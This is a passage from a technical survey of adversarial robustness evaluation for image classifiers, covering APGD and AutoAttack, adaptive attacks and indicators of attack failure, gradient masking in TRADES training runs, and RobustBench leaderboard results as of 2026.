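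APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the previous check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

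Croce and Hein compared APGD with 1,000 steps of fixed-step PGD with momentum on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including Mądry and colleagues' own. For every step size they tried, the loss under PGD levelled off below the value APGD reached. This confirms that an attack hasn't necessarily found the maximum when more steps stop raising the loss.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Averaged over 43 published models, the best fixed-step PGD reduced accuracy to 54.8% when it maximized cross-entropy and to 50.5% when it maximized the DLR loss. APGD, which adapts its step size, reduced accuracy to 48.5% with the DLR loss. Some of these models mask their gradients, so the averages overstate the difference for ordinary adversarial training.

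Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under the attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten points.

A fixed ensemble is limited to the attacks its designers chose. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the manual choice with an automatic search over combinations of attacks. AutoAttack is still commonly used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). That paper also summarizes a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which advises testers to use diverse attacks, check that the attacks have converged, and adapt them to the defence.

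### Adaptive attacks and signs of failure

Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, commonly use two techniques. If part of the defence has no useful derivative, as with JPEG compression, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs that part normally but treats its output as equal to its input during backpropagation. If the defence is random, or its gradients are very noisy, the attacker can use expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over many random draws.

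It is harder to tell when an attack needs such repairs. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, notes that 13 defences published after the 2019 checklist still turned out to be less robust than first reported, and proposes six automatic checks.

| What the check detects | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | a component without a useful derivative | BPDA |
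| Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | randomness or a very jagged loss | average the loss over random draws |
| The last point fails, but an earlier one caused an error | the code returns the last point instead of the best | keep the best point |
| The loss was still improving by 1% or more of its range over the last ten steps | too few steps or a poor step size | tune both |
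| The perturbation fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | the attack ignores part of the defence | attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | a flat region or a bad local optimum | change the loss |

The returned-point error affected the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries. The last check works because, without a limit on the perturbation, the adversary could replace the image with one from another class, so an adversarial example must exist.

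Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, most of them already known to have faulty evaluations, and used the results to repair the attacks. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack on 100 test images, so one percentage point is one image.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
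| k-winners-take-all activations | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of attacked inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Extra class for attacked inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Repairing the attack on the diverse ensemble only required running PGD for 100 steps instead of ten. The detector and distillation rows show why an attack ensemble needs more than one loss. In each, one version of APGD failed on most images while the other succeeded on nearly all of them. Both versions were far weaker than the repaired attack against the k-winners-take-all network and JPEG compression. As a control, Pintor and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with 100 steps of PGD. The network kept 48% accuracy, and none of the checks indicated a problem.

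Pintor and colleagues then tested six published robust models with APGD, and the last check failed for all six. They call all these evaluations unreliable, but their evidence is weak. They ran the check on only ten images per model, and for five of the six models it failed on just two to five images. An attack that searches poorly far from the original image may also still search the small ball around that image well. They warn, too, that passing every check doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

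### TRADES runs that looked too robust

The defences in the table have unusual components that mask gradients. TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, can also mask gradients in some runs and not in others with identical settings. It minimizes the cross-entropy on the original image plus $\beta$ times a second term, which measures how far the adversary can move the network's predicted probabilities from those for the original image. The attack used in training maximizes this second term and doesn't use the correct label.

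*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) compares runs on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seed. All used $\epsilon=8/255$, $\beta=3$, a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.1 and a ten-step training attack. The table gives accuracy for one run of each kind.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
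| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks more robust than the regular one under ten-step PGD, but AutoAttack shows that it is only about half as robust. The clearest sign of gradient masking is that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does much better on the unstable network than attacks that use them. It should do worse, as it does on the regular network.

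The study calls a run unstable if its accuracy is at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 30 runs at $\beta=1$ were unstable, but only one of 30 was at $\beta=6$. At $\beta=3$, ten of ten runs were unstable at batch size 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 at batch size 128 reduced the count from ten to none.

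More classes also made instability more likely. At $\beta=3$ and batch size 256, none of the six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable, but all three runs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, were. Reducing the learning rate during training did not prevent instability at $\beta=1$, where accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

The training attack appears to be the cause. When the experimenters replaced it with ordinary PGD on the correct label, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy was 4.2 points, about the same as in regular runs, compared with 14.7 points in unstable ones. Accuracy without an attack also fell by about three points. The failure in the unstable runs resembles catastrophic overfitting, except that the training attack takes ten steps instead of one.

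Accuracy under PGD barely changed when the masking began, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) rose sharply in the same epoch. The study therefore proposes monitoring FOSC and, whenever it exceeds a threshold, adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With this change, the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack was 4.5 points. Choosing the final checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD, as the experimenters did for the unstable runs, makes the problem worse because it favours networks on which PGD is a weak attack.

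### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench ranks published models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that the benchmark generally accepts only deterministic models that have nonzero gradients and do not run an optimization while classifying. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

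On 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model at $\epsilon=8/255$ had 93.68% accuracy without an attack and 73.71% robust accuracy, and no later attack on the list had lowered its robust accuracy. Bartoldson et al. trained the model with an additional 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% regardless of training compute. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the ball change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

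For ImageNet at $\epsilon=4/255$, MIMIR Swin-L led in May 2026, with 78.62% accuracy without an attack and 59.68% robust accuracy. The runner-up had 59.56% robust accuracy, a difference of six images if the test used 5,000, as in Croce and colleagues' example command. They list only one robust accuracy per ImageNet model, so readers cannot tell from the list whether a later attack lowered it.

Among ordinary adversarially trained networks on the CIFAR-10 list, the lowest known robust accuracy is at most 0.13 percentage points below the AutoAttack result. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and another network's from 38.83% to 38.77%. Some of these differences may be small only because nobody has tried a new attack on the model.

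The drops from the originally published figures are larger because the original tests were weaker. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 45.8% under 20-step PGD to 44.0% under AutoAttack, and that of Wong and colleagues' one-step network fell from 46.1% to 43.2%. A 2020 network from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* fell from 58% to 53.4%. By contrast, several defences at the bottom of the list have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one has 0%.

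Additions to already robust networks have done less well. MeanSparse changes a trained network so that small deviations of its internal features from their means have no effect. Another defence adds a neural ODE block, a layer that solves a differential equation. The table compares each modified network with its original network. The adapted attacks on MeanSparse used BPDA, and those on the ODE block included perturbations computed on the original network.

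| Addition | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, 2023 CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ODE block, 2021 CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four additions seemed to raise robust accuracy by at least one point, but under the adapted attack the modified networks all did worse than the originals. This may be partly because they faced more attacks, but no evidence of a gain remains.

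### What test accuracy implies about training

The regular TRADES run gives a rough estimate of how much ten-step PGD misses. PGD caused errors on 29.2% of the images and AutoAttack on 33.4%, so PGD missed at least an eighth of the vulnerable images. In the unstable run, it missed at least 40%. On the small PGD-trained MNIST network whose exact error a solver had computed, PGD missed 12%.

Most of the difference in the regular run comes from the targeted DLR attack's different objective and nine separate searches, not from a poor solution of the inner problem. On this network, one hundred steps of APGD on the cross-entropy lowered accuracy by only half a point compared with ten steps of PGD, while the targeted DLR attack lowered it by a further 2.6 points. The small drop from APGD does not establish that ten-step PGD comes close to the maximum cross-entropy, because both attacks could stop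 at similar local maxima.

Re-testing with AutoAttack does not measure the suboptimality gap during training. AutoAttack counts the finished network's errors on test images, whereas the gap concerns the loss on training images at every update.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the exact robust accuracy of a leading model. Complete verifiers cannot handle networks of that size, so the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.71% is an upper bound with no useful lower bound. Years of failed attempts to lower such figures are good evidence about what attackers can find, but there may be adversarial examples that no known attack finds.

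One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a five-layer network from certified training, does have a lower bound on its robust accuracy. The network has 44.73% accuracy without an attack and 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its certificate guarantees 32.24%, so AutoAttack overstates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But certified training makes a network easy to verify, and AutoAttack's estimate may be less accurate for a much larger network trained against a gradient attack.
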